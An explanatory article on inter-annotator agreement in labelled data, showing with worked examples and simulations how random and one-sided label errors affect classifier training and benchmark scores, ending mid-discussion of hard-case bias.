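# Annotator disagreement in labelled data: random noise and patterns a model can learn

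## How labels are made and how agreement is measured

Annotator disagreement occurs when annotators give different labels to the same item. An annotator (called a "coder" in older papers) is a person, or now often an AI model, that assigns labels to items. The items may be sentences, images, medical notes or a chatbot's answers, and the labels usually come from a fixed list, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". In supervised machine learning, a program called a classifier learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Researchers then test it on labelled examples that they kept out of the training, so annotators' mistakes can harm both the training and the testing.

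Researchers usually judge a set of labels by having at least two people label some of the same items and summarizing their agreement in a single score, called an agreement coefficient. Many treat the data as sound once the score passes 0.8. The score measures how much the annotators disagree, but not whether their disagreements are random or follow a pattern that a model could learn.

### From guidelines to a training label

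Suppose a team has recorded some conversations and wants to label each utterance by what the speaker is doing with it, such as stating something, asking for information or making an offer. Linguists call these categories dialogue acts, and much of the early argument about agreement in language research concerned them. The team writes guidelines that define each label and gives them to two annotators along with the transcripts. One of the utterances is "Would you like some tea?", an example from Artstein's handbook chapter *Inter-annotator Agreement* (2017). The first annotator labels it an offer, while the second goes by its form and labels it a request for information.

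A training set normally has one label per item, so when annotators disagree, the team has to choose a label. It might bring in a third annotator and take a vote, ask a senior colleague to decide, or keep the first annotator's label. More often, nobody discovers the disagreement. As Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of the subject, teams typically have several annotators label a small subset of the data, measure agreement there, and give each remaining item to only one annotator. That annotator's choice becomes the training label, even if others would have chosen differently.

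Artstein describes the standard procedure as a loop of writing guidelines, testing them on a sample, studying the disagreements, revising the guidelines, and testing again until agreement is high enough to start the full labelling. The test is meaningful only if the sample represents the rest of the material and the annotators work alone from the written guidelines. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, warns against picking close acquaintances as annotators or letting them settle doubtful cases by talking them over. Both practices raise agreement, but another team using the same guidelines might not reproduce it.

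*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008), a paper on what agreement scores can guarantee, distinguishes an item's true label from its observed label. The true label is the one the item would get if someone applied the labelling scheme correctly, though Reidsma and Carletta concede that some disagreements raise doubt about whether every item has one. The observed label is the one an annotator gave. A classifier learns from observed labels, and researchers nearly always test it on observed labels too, so its measured accuracy is how often it matches them. Nobody can compute its real accuracy, which is how often it matches the true labels, without an answer key. If the tea question is truly an offer but the test uses the second annotator's different label, a classifier that correctly predicts "offer" is marked wrong.

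Agreement is a partial substitute for the missing answer key. Disagreement shows that at least one annotator is wrong or that the scheme does not fit the data, but annotators who agree may both be wrong. Artstein calls reliability necessary but not sufficient for correct labels, and Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses who share a prejudice. No measure of disagreement can detect an error that every annotator makes. For example, two people who both mark every polite offer as a request for information will agree perfectly on those offers.

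### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, but some of this agreement is due to chance. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, calculates how often two annotators would agree if they labelled at random. With two equally used labels, they would agree half of the time, and with four, a quarter of the time. If both gave one of two labels to 95% of the items, they would agree on 90.5% by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Artstein gives a more extreme example, a text of over 19,000 tokens (roughly, words) in which about 200 tokens report a change in the name of a gene. Two annotators could each mark 200 tokens, have none in common, and still agree on 98% of the text.

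The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, the coefficient now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is the amount by which it did. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Agreement below chance gives a negative value, and the gene annotators, despite their 98% agreement, would score about −0.01.

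Artstein and Poesio give a small example, in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **B: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so observed agreement is 0.70. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each annotator kept to the same overall proportions but ignored what the utterances say. Both would then choose "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the utterances and "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so chance agreement is 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.348, which means the annotators achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

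Krippendorff's alpha, the other widely used coefficient, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of annotators, can be calculated when labels are missing, and can treat a near miss (four stars against five) as less serious than a larger disagreement. Alpha estimates chance from all the annotators' labels pooled, whereas Cohen's kappa keeps each annotator's proportions separate, so alpha for the table above is slightly different from kappa, at 0.344. In a ten-item example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers agree on six items and alpha is only 0.095.

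### Where 0.67 and 0.8 come from

Computational linguists commonly regard a score of 0.8 as good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta trace this rule to one page of Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Content analysts have people code texts such as newspaper articles and then draw conclusions from the codes. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two variables that both came from annotators "tend to be insignificant" when reliability falls below 0.8.

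Suppose annotators code each article for topic and tone, and an analyst wants to know whether crime stories are more negative than others. Random mistakes in either column weaken the measured relation, and enough of them will hide a real one. Requiring a minimum agreement score guards against this. But the argument came with the caveat that the disagreement must be random noise, which Reidsma and Carletta put at the centre of their paper. If marking an article as "crime" makes an annotator more likely to mark its tone as "negative", the coding inflates the correlation or creates a false one, and collecting more articles only makes the false result look more certain. Krippendorff therefore advised analysts to look for structure in the disagreement and consider how it might affect their use of the data. Reidsma and Carletta remark that computational linguists have rarely done so.

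Carletta's 1996 paper brought these thresholds to computational linguistics. Dialogue researchers were then reporting agreement in ways that could not be compared. Carletta reviews four of them, including agreement with a designated expert and agreement with the majority (which by construction can never fall below 50%), and proposes kappa as a common measure. The paper also passes on the thresholds from content analysis: above 0.8 for good reliability, and 0.67 to 0.8 for "tentative conclusions". Krippendorff had stated them for alpha, but Carletta treats the two coefficients as one because they are so close. Carletta also repeats Krippendorff's warning that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the data will be used, but the field adopted the thresholds more readily than the warning.

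Artstein and Poesio, after surveying a decade of practice, call the choice of an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art". They report that many medical researchers follow a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch, on which anything between 0.6 and 0.8 counts as "substantial". Krippendorff, whose book supplied the cut-off used in computational linguistics, was by 2004 calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". A score of 0.7 is therefore substantial in a medical journal, fit for tentative conclusions in computational linguistics, and too low by Krippendorff's later standard.

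A more basic objection to the 0.8 rule is that machine learning does not correlate two hand-coded variables. A classifier's features, such as the words of an utterance or the pitch of the speaker's voice, generally come from automatic measurement. Only the label comes from an annotator, and it is used both to train the classifier and to test it. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that the 0.8 rule, one of the cut-offs Carletta had earlier brought into the field, is irrelevant to this use. In their simulations, a classifier copes well with random errors but appears more accurate than it is when the errors have a pattern.

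Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement scores predict poorly how well a classifier will learn, but reply that the scores were never meant to predict this. A coefficient tests whether people can apply a labelling scheme consistently, and if they cannot, it is doubtful that a classifier learns anything meaningful from their labels. This seems right, and it makes the coefficient useful while a team is still writing its guidelines, but it does not justify treating a score of 0.8 as proof that data is fit for training.

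Current advice has moved away from fixed thresholds. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among agreement measures, James (2026) notes that no scale for interpreting the scores is universally accepted, and that scores from different measures are not always comparable. James asks researchers to report a confidence interval with every score. By Cohen's approximate formula, the kappa of 0.348 from 100 utterances has a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.54, which runs from near-chance to middling agreement. James also recommends reporting how widely the labels spread on each item, checking for systematic disagreement between classes of item and groups of annotators, and describing the annotators' training and interface. Much of this repeats Krippendorff's advice, given some 46 years earlier, to look at the structure of the disagreement.

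### Why annotators disagree

A random error is a labelling error that, given the true label, does not depend on the item's features or on who labels it. Systematic disagreement is disagreement predictable from the item, the label or the annotator. The definitions overlap in one case. If all annotators mistake offers for requests at the same rate, whatever the wording, each mistake is random given the true label, but anyone who knows the label can predict where mistakes will be common.

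*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, groups the sources of disagreement by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotators, and marks which tend to produce systematic variation and which random variation. Slips are the clearest case of random error. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of hitting the wrong key and confusing two cells in a spreadsheet. Even slips are not perfectly random, because annotators tire and may make more mistakes late in a session, and a wrong key is more likely to be one next to the right key.

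Unclear guidelines tend to produce systematic disagreement. If the guidelines do not specify whether a polite question counts as an offer, each annotator is likely to adopt their own rule and stick to it. Two annotators with opposite rules will then disagree on every polite question in the data. An annotator with no rule might guess each time, which looks more like noise, but the guessing still affects only polite questions.

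Ambiguous items also produce systematic disagreement, by the definition above. Some texts give too little information to fix a label, and others support two readings. An annotator's choice on such an item may be close to random, and the same person may choose differently a week later. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Slips are unlikely to account for all of that inconsistency. Even if individual choices are unpredictable, someone who knows which items are ambiguous can predict where annotators will disagree.

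Annotators can also overuse a label, meaning they choose it more often than is correct. Reidsma and Carletta mention recordings full of utterances consisting only of "Yeah", which can signal agreement or merely show that the listener is still following. An individual annotator can easily favour one of these labels throughout. Such overuse is systematic, and if one person labels most of a project's data, it affects most of the training set.

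Some disagreement comes from what annotators know or believe rather than from habit. Xu and Jurgens describe studies in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and others in which annotators' racial and political attitudes correlated with their judgements of toxicity. On less socially charged tasks, such as rating how similar two words are, annotators' demographic traits do not consistently explain their differences.

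Annotators who differ systematically from the majority can still be right. Artstein reports a study in which people judged how likely a condition was from a doctor's hedged note, such as "possible early pneumonia". Annotators with medical training consistently read the hedges as expressing a higher likelihood than lay annotators did, so the disagreement was predictable from the annotator's background. Doctors write these notes for other doctors, so Artstein thinks it reasonable to assume that the medically trained annotators came closer to what the writers meant. On that assumption, a team that dismissed them as biased because they were outnumbered would have discarded the better labels.

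Baden and colleagues go further and argue that in some cases neither side is wrong. They call disagreement valid when other annotators would reproduce it because it reflects a property of the text. For example, a politician may word a promise so that two audiences understand it differently, and a scheme that allows only one label cannot record both readings. They argue that the usual remedy, tightening the guidelines until annotators agree, risks misrepresenting the text to get a higher agreement score. The argument is persuasive for political speech but much weaker for tasks such as marking the verbs in a sentence, where most disputed cases do have an answer. For many tasks between these two, it is hard to say whether a true label exists.

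The coefficient does not reflect any of these differences. Krippendorff (2008), in *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data*, observed that most reliability measures do not separate the kinds of disagreement, and proposed additional measures to report alongside alpha. In the 100 utterances above, the annotators disagreed on 30, and in 20 of those B said "statement" where A said "request". If the 70 agreements stay the same but the 30 disagreements split evenly, 15 each way, alpha is 0.344. If B says "statement" and A says "request" in all 30, alpha is still 0.344, because the pooled totals are the same.

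Cohen's kappa rises from 0.341 when the disagreements are evenly split to 0.400 when they all run in the same direction. As the annotators' overall proportions diverge, the agreement expected by chance falls, so the observed agreement counts for more. Artstein and Poesio partly defend this behaviour, arguing that when an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both say "buy", the advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. But it may be undesirable for someone about to train a classifier on B's labels, because the data scores higher when the disagreement is one-sided.

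An even split does not prove that the errors are random, since both annotators may be mislabelling the same kind of utterance in opposite directions. To find out, one has to go back to the 30 items they disagreed on and ask what form the disagreement takes, which is the question Reidsma and Carletta thought their colleagues should have been asking.

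## What random and one-sided errors do to a classifier

Reidsma and Carletta didn't have the true labels for real data, so they created an artificial dataset in which they knew every one. They then added errors to the labels in controlled ways and compared a classifier's measured accuracy with its accuracy on the true labels.

### The simulation

Reidsma and Carletta used a Bayesian network to generate 3,000 items, each with one of five labels and a single feature with five possible values. The feature could stand for a speaker's intonation, for example, and the label for a dialogue act. In this simple case, the network is little more than a table of probabilities linking labels to feature values. Each label made up between 17% and 25% of the items. A simulated annotator then replaced some of the true labels with wrong ones to produce the observed labels.

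Reidsma and Carletta trained a neural network on the observed labels of 2,000 items. They then scored its predictions on the other 1,000 against the observed labels and, separately, against the true ones.

They repeated this at eight strengths of relationship between feature and label, measured by Cramér's phi, which works somewhat like a correlation coefficient for categories. Phi ran from 0.06, which they call weak, to 0.45, which they call very strong. They also made 200 versions of the observed labels, varying the number of errors enough to cover the whole range of kappa from 0 to 1. To find the kappa for each version, they had the simulated annotator and a second annotator who made as many mistakes label the same fresh batch of items separately, much as in a real agreement check.

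With random errors, measured accuracy rose with kappa, from 20% at a kappa of 0, which is no better than guessing among five labels. Real accuracy was higher, because correct predictions were counted as mistakes wherever the observed label was wrong. The gap was widest where the feature and the label were strongly related. The network could ignore the errors even at very low kappa, because they contained no pattern to learn.

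A later simulation shows that a model may need little agreement between annotators when their errors are random. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) disputes the common belief that a model cannot agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Its two simulated annotators apply the same rule noisily. The higher an item's value on a single scale, the more likely they are to label it positive. Each annotator labelled half of a 1,000-item training set, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Averaged over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, which is below every cut-off in use, yet a simple model trained on their labels agreed with them at about 0.35. The model does better because it always picks the more likely label, whereas the annotators sometimes pick the less likely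 one. Its lead shrank, and in some settings disappeared, when Richie and colleagues hid from the model one of two features that the annotators relied on.

The result was very different for Reidsma and Carletta's other kind of error, where the annotator overused the rarest of the five labels. At low kappa, the measured accuracy was higher than the real accuracy because the network had learned the annotator's habit along with the task. On some test items, the network and the annotator both wrongly chose the overused label, so the prediction was counted as correct.

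The stronger the relationship, the lower kappa had to fall before measured accuracy became too high. For a very strong relationship, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55, which most researchers would already consider poor. For moderate and strong relationships, it began at values they commonly tolerate. For a weak relationship, it could begin above 0.8.

### Equal kappa, opposite results

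The effect can be worked out by hand in a smaller example with 900 items, of which 300 are truly A, 300 are B and 300 are C, and two pairs of annotators who all work independently. The annotators in the first pair make scattered errors, each mislabelling 15% of the items, with the mistakes split evenly between the two wrong labels. The annotators in the second pair overuse C, each labelling every C item correctly but also labelling 25% of the A and B items as C.

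The annotators with scattered errors agree when both are right (0.85² = 72.25% of items) or when both make the same mistake (2 × 0.075² = 1.1%). Their observed agreement is therefore about 73.4%. Each uses the three labels equally often, so chance agreement is 33.3%, and kappa is (0.734 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.60.

The annotators who overuse C agree on all the C items. On the A and B items, they agree when both keep the right label (0.75² = 56.25%) or both switch to C (0.25² = 6.25%), for a total of 62.5%. Observed agreement over all three groups is (62.5 + 62.5 + 100) / 3 = 75%. Each annotator uses C for half of the items and A and B for a quarter each, so chance agreement is 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.5² = 37.5%. Kappa is again (0.75 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.60.

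The error rates are also similar. An annotator with scattered errors mislabels 135 of the 900 items, and one who overuses C mislabels 150. A team going by the usual statistics would have little reason to prefer one set of labels to the other.

Now suppose a classifier has to learn from one annotator's labels with the help of a single feature, which points to the true label half of the time and to each of the other labels a quarter of the time. Among the items for which the feature points to A, half are truly A, a quarter are B and a quarter are C. The annotators' errors change these proportions:

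| Label observed when the feature points to A | Scattered errors | Overuse of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.075 = 46.25% | 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% |
| B | 26.9% | 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75% |
| C | 26.9% | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 43.75% |

To match as many observed labels as possible, a classifier should predict the most common label for each feature value. If errors are scattered, that is still the label the feature points to, so the classifier follows the feature. If annotators overuse C, the most common label is C for every feature value, so the best classifier for these labels ignores the feature and always answers C.

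| Classifier | Scattered errors: measured | Scattered errors: real | Overuse of C: measured | Overuse of C: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the feature | 46.3% | 50% | 45.8% | 50% |
| Always answers C | 33.3% | 33.3% | **50%** | 33.3% |

Scattered errors make the classifier's test score almost four points too low, but the better classifier still scores higher. If annotators overuse label C, however, a classifier that has learned nothing about the items scores higher than one that is right 1.5 times as often. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would not correct this, because C would still be the most common label.

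The annotators who overuse C mislabel A and B items as C at random, regardless of the feature. Their errors differ from the scattered ones only in that they all go to the same label, and this is enough to spoil both the classifier and the test.

### The turning point

Changing how often the annotators turn A and B items into C reproduces the turning point from Reidsma and Carletta's simulation.

| A and B items turned into C | Kappa | Best classifier by the test | Measured accuracy | Real accuracy |
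|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | follows the feature | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.82 | follows the feature | 48.3% | 50% |
| 25% | 0.60 | always answers C | 50% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 0.43 | always answers C | 60% | 33.3% |

The switch comes at 20%, where kappa is 0.67, which happens to be the lower of the two traditional cut-offs. Both classifiers have a measured accuracy of 46.7% at that point, so a researcher watching the test score would not notice real accuracy drop from 50% to 33.3%. Above 20%, measured accuracy rises as the annotators get worse.

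Wrong labels in the test set can lower measured accuracy by penalizing correct predictions, but they can also raise it by rewarding a classifier that shares the annotators' habit of overusing one label. When the feature is informative, the classifier relies on it and the penalty dominates. When the feature is less informative, the classifier falls back on the most common label, and the annotators' overuse determines which label is most common.

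The feature in the example has a Cramér's phi of 0.25, between what Reidsma and Carletta call moderate and strong. Raising it to 0.45 moves the switch down to a kappa of about 0.53, and lowering it to 0.06 moves the switch up to about 0.89. These values are close to those Reidsma and Carletta found with five labels and a neural network (about 0.55 and above 0.8), which suggests that the effect depends little on the details of their set-up.

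### How far the result carries

The simulation has a single feature, where a real classifier may use thousands, and only two types of error, which never occur together. Reidsma and Carletta acknowledge that real annotators make both systematic and random errors, and that different learning algorithms may react differently to the same pattern. They also call it an open question how strong the relationships in real language data are. A team that does not know the strength of the relationship in its own data cannot tell which turning point applies. So although the simulation can show that a kappa of 0.8 guarantees nothing, it cannot supply a better cut-off.

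Reidsma and Carletta found that their results did not change markedly when they used alpha instead of kappa, or when they increased or decreased the size of the dataset. The worked example makes both findings plausible. Alpha and kappa are identical there (apart from a tiny correction for sample size) because the two annotators in each pair use the labels in the same proportions, and none of the percentages depend on there being 900 items. For complicated cases, Reidsma and Carletta advise running a similar simulation with the kind and amount of disagreement one suspects in one's own data. They also propose a test for patterns among the items on which annotators disagree.

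Another assumption is that the second annotator is as error-prone as the first. Suppose the training labels come from an annotator who mislabels 25% of A and B items as C, as before. If the second annotator makes the same kind of error at the same rate, but independently, kappa is 0.60. If the second annotator makes no mistakes, kappa is 0.75, and if they make exactly the same mistakes, it is 1. The classifier is equally bad in all three cases because it learns from the same labels.

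Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023) simulated five coders in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*. The coders decided whether a concept was present in each document, and about a fifth of the documents contained it. They either made random errors or misjudged the importance of certain document characteristics, each in their own way or all in the same way. Oschatz and colleagues compared a classifier's observed F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both false alarms and misses, with its true F1. A shared bias lowered true F1 at every level of alpha. Biases that differed from coder to coder did less harm than random errors, since they tended to cancel out.

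The error in the observed score depended on how the team built its dataset. With one coder per document, or a majority vote, the score tended to be slightly too low. It was much too high when the team kept only the documents on which all the coders agreed. With a shared bias and an alpha of 0.4, observed F1 was then 0.15 to 0.2 too high on average, and 0.5 too high in the worst cases. Oschatz and colleagues suggest that this filter leaves only easy documents in both the training and test sets. Shared errors therefore do not always inflate the score. The slight underestimates differ from what Reidsma and Carletta found for label overuse. One likely reason is that the coders in the Oschatz study misread certain characteristics of the documents instead of favouring one label throughout.

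Despite these results, Oschatz and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.8. That threshold is reasonable protection against random errors, but it doesn't protect against the shared bias they warn about most strongly.

One-sided errors can also do more damage than a larger number of random ones when labels are used for purposes other than training a classifier. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a paper on disagreement among AI annotators, simulates a drug study in which annotators record harmful side effects. The drug's true effect on these events, as a regression coefficient, is 1.0. Labels from an annotator with random errors give an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators are more accurate overall, but their errors are one-sided. One misses events mainly among treated patients, which gives an estimate of 0.37 and makes the drug look much safer than it is. The other misses events mainly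 among untreated patients, which gives an estimate of 1.43 and makes the drug look more harmful than it is.

In active learning, the model helps choose the items that people label next. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer, in *Evaluating the Impact of Coder Errors on Active Learning*, found that systematic noise from biased annotators can seriously harm this process too, but that filtering out inconsistent labels made it far more robust.

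### One-sided errors in a real benchmark

Few real datasets have a second, better set of labels, but Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, produced one for RVL-CDIP, a widely used test of document classification. The dataset consists of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators never published definitions of the types, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. Seven student annotators spent about two years checking every page. They judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong.

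Many of the errors run in one direction. The reviewers moved 3,878 "letters" to another type, 83.9% of them to memos, and 2,129 "invoices", 86.7% of them to budgets. Larson and Leach acknowledge that another team might draw the line between letters and memos elsewhere, so some of these errors are departures from their definitions more than plain mistakes. This distinction makes no difference to a classifier, because the training and test labels follow the same convention.

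The models had learned that convention. The reviewers relabelled 1,166 pages in the test set. LayoutLMv3, a model that uses both the text and the image of a page, predicted the old label for 75.8% of these pages and the corrected one for 15.7%. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies predicted the old label for 56.8% and the corrected one for 34.6%. Correcting these labels lowers LayoutLMv3's accuracy on the cleaned test set of 36,446 pages by about 1.9 points, and the simpler classifier's by about 0.7.

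The published scores are not necessarily too high overall. Most of the trained models scored higher on the cleaned test set than on the original, because the cleaning also removed about 3,550 pages that fitted no type, fitted several, or remained in doubt, and models do worse on those. Only LayoutLMv3 and Donut, the two most accurate models under the original labels, scored lower, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. On the original labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8%, against 93.1% for a simple classifier that combined word frequencies with ready-made image features. On the corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 trailed by 94.6% to 94.8%. After Larson and Leach retrained both on corrected labels, it led again, by 97.5% to 97.1%.

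The original test therefore exaggerated the stronger model's lead by counting reproduced errors as correct answers. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports a similar effect in several popular datasets. Larger models matched the given labels better, but on the mislabelled test items they did worse than smaller models once the labels were corrected. The overall rankings on those benchmarks did not change, however. Stronger models do not always copy more errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong language models trained on weaker models' labels, the strongest models imitated their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller models did.

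RVL-CDIP also shows how a model can use a feature to reproduce errors, which Reidsma and Carletta's simulation left out. Most of the pages bear identification codes from the lawsuits, which reflect a page's place in the archive, and that place is correlated with the page's original label. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the image-based models lost between 2.2 and 3.6 points on pages with a clear type. They lost between 11.6 and 18.3 points on pages that fitted no type, fitted several or remained in doubt. The models had been using the codes mainly to reproduce labels that the page's content did not support.

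The damage done by the original labels is clearer on documents from other sources. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 such pages, none with such codes. Retraining LayoutLMv3 on corrected labels raised its accuracy by about 3 points on the cleaned RVL-CDIP test set and by about 13 points on the new pages, from 83.7% to 97.2%. Nearly all of the gain on the new pages came from handwritten ones. The model recognized at most 31% of these when trained on the original labels and 93% when trained on the corrected labels.

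## When label errors average out and when they do not

Whether label errors average out depends on what determines the chance of an error. That chance may be the same for every item, depend on the item's true label, or depend on the item itself. With only two labels, short formulas show how much harm each kind of error does and whether more data can repair it.

### The same error rate for every item

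Suppose an annotator flips each label, positive or negative, with the same probability e. Researchers call this random classification noise. Let p be the probability that an item with certain features is truly positive. The annotator labels such an item positive either by leaving a true positive alone or by flipping a true negative, so

observed probability = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is ½, the observed probability is also ½. If p is above ½, so is the observed probability, as long as e is under ½. A classifier that picks the more common label for each kind of item therefore makes the same choices from the flawed labels as it would from correct ones. The flips only move the probabilities towards ½. With e = 0.2, a p of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and a p of 0.6 becomes 0.56.

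Smaller differences take more data to detect. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, introduced this model of noise and worked out how much more. In their running example, a customs official learns to recognize smugglers by searching travellers' luggage, and some searches give the wrong answer. The official has a list of candidate rules, one of them correct, and keeps the rule that disagrees with the fewest search results. A rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers disagrees with

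d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + (1 − 2e)d

of the results, while the correct rule disagrees with a share e. The gap between them is (1 − 2e)d, where without errors it would be d. If e is 0.4, for example, a rule that is wrong about 10% of travellers disagrees with 42% of the results and the correct rule with 40%. Chance variation in these rates shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the official needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many. That is about 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. At 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 they point to the opposite of the correct rule.

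Suppose two annotators flip labels independently at the same rate e, and the two labels are equally common. The annotators agree when neither flips or both do, so their agreement is (1 − e)² + e². Chance agreement is ½, so kappa is exactly (1 − 2e)². Noise at this rate multiplies the data needed by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1/κ. A kappa of 0.8 therefore requires a quarter more data than perfect labels would, and a kappa of 0.36, which fails both of the usual cut-offs, requires 2.8 times as much. Under these conditions, enough labels still lead to the right classifier even when kappa is low.

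The same algebra recovers real accuracy from measured accuracy. A test counts a prediction as correct if the model is right and the label is right, or if both are wrong. Measured accuracy is therefore e + (1 − 2e) times real accuracy, and

real accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

With 10% of test labels flipped, a model that scores 82% has a real accuracy of 90%, and a perfect model scores 90%. The better of two models is still expected to score higher, but its expected lead shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size, where e is the share of flipped labels. A score of 93% on this test would imply an impossible real accuracy of 104%. Unless e is wrong or the test set is very small, such a score means that the model makes some of the same mistakes as the annotators.

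Using the formula requires knowing e. If two annotators flip labels independently at the same rate e and agree on a share A of items, then 1 − 2e is the square root of 2A − 1, so 82% agreement gives an e of 0.1. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, extend the idea to any number of labels, using a table of how often each pair of labels occurs together. Their method requires that all annotators have the same symmetric confusion rates, that their errors are independent given the true label, that the share of each class is known, and that any classes annotators confuse with each other are equally common. Independence is the doubtful assumption, because annotators may share a misreading. They then agree when they are both wrong, so the estimate of e is too low.

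Even when label errors leave the best decision unchanged, an algorithm may fail to find it. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for very simple rules, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Practical algorithms minimize something easier, and some of these substitutes work badly when labels contain random errors. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues cite Long and Servedio's proof that a large family of boosting methods is inherently unsuited to random label noise. Boosting repeatedly gives more weight to the items it gets wrong, which often include mislabelled ones. By contrast, *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives conditions under which label noise does not slow the rate at which support vector machines, another common type of classifier, approach the best possible accuracy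 as data grows.

### Error rates that differ by label

Now suppose annotators miss a share m of the true positives and wrongly mark a share f of the true negatives as positive. These errors still count as random given the true label. The observed probability becomes

(1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p

and it exceeds ½ when

p > (½ − f) / (1 − m − f)

The right-hand side is the shifted threshold that Natarajan and colleagues derive. It equals ½ only if m and f are the same.

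Suppose annotators miss 40% of toxic comments and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. A classifier trained on their labels calls a comment toxic only if the probability that it is toxic is at least 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. If 1,000 comments share the same features and 700 of them are toxic, the annotators flag 420 of the toxic comments and 15 of the harmless ones, 435 in all. Measured against these labels, a classifier that calls all 1,000 comments harmless is 56.5% accurate, and one that calls them all toxic is 43.5% accurate. Their real accuracies are 30% and 70%.

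The threshold falls instead if annotators overuse the positive label. If they catch every toxic comment but also flag 30% of the harmless ones, it drops to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. This is the two-label version of the overuse that misled the classifiers in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. Strong features protected the classifiers there because they leave few items with a p between the shifted threshold and ½. More data doesn't correct the errors on those items, because the classifier only learns the wrong threshold more exactly.

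If the two rates are known, it is easy to correct for them by changing the classifier's threshold. A true probability of ½ corresponds to an observed probability of (1 − m + f)/2, which is 0.325 for the annotators who miss 40%. A classifier that flags every comment with an observed probability above 0.325 makes the same decisions as one trained on correct labels. Natarajan and colleagues get the same effect by weighting mistakes during training, so that a missed positive counts more than a false alarm (here the weights are 0.675 and 0.325). In their experiments, they tuned the weight as a single setting, and on one artificial dataset their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

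### Errors concentrated on hard items

Both corrections assume that all items with the same true label are equally likely to be mislabelled. Angluin and Laird give a two-item example of what can happen otherwise. Item a makes up 10% of the data, and annotators mislabel it 60% of the time. Item b makes up the other 90%, and they mislabel it 48% of the time. Both items are truly positive, so the correct rule calls both positive and disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the average error rate. A rule that calls only b positive disagrees with 47.2%, so choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements gives the wrong one. This method can therefore fail even when the average error rate is below ½, if the rate for some items is above ½.

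Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, studied a version of this problem that seems closer to real labelling. In their model an item is either easy, so that every annotator gives it the same label, or hard, so that each annotator in effect flips a coin, which may be biased and may differ between annotators. Hard items have no dependable label, so a model's mistakes on them are difficult to assess. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov therefore focus on the easy items, and define hard case bias as the share of easy test items that a model gets wrong because of hard items in its training data.

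They first consider a learner that places a straight boundary where it makes the fewest errors on the training labels. For the worst case, they put all the hard items in a narrow band just to the positive side of the true boundary, with a few easy positive items between that boundary and the band. The labels in the band are fair coin flips, so about half are negative, usually with a small surplus of one label. If there are more negatives, the learner can match more of the band's labels by moving its boundary to the far side of the band, but it then gets the easy items in between wrong. This reduces its training errors only if the surplus is larger than the number of those easy items.

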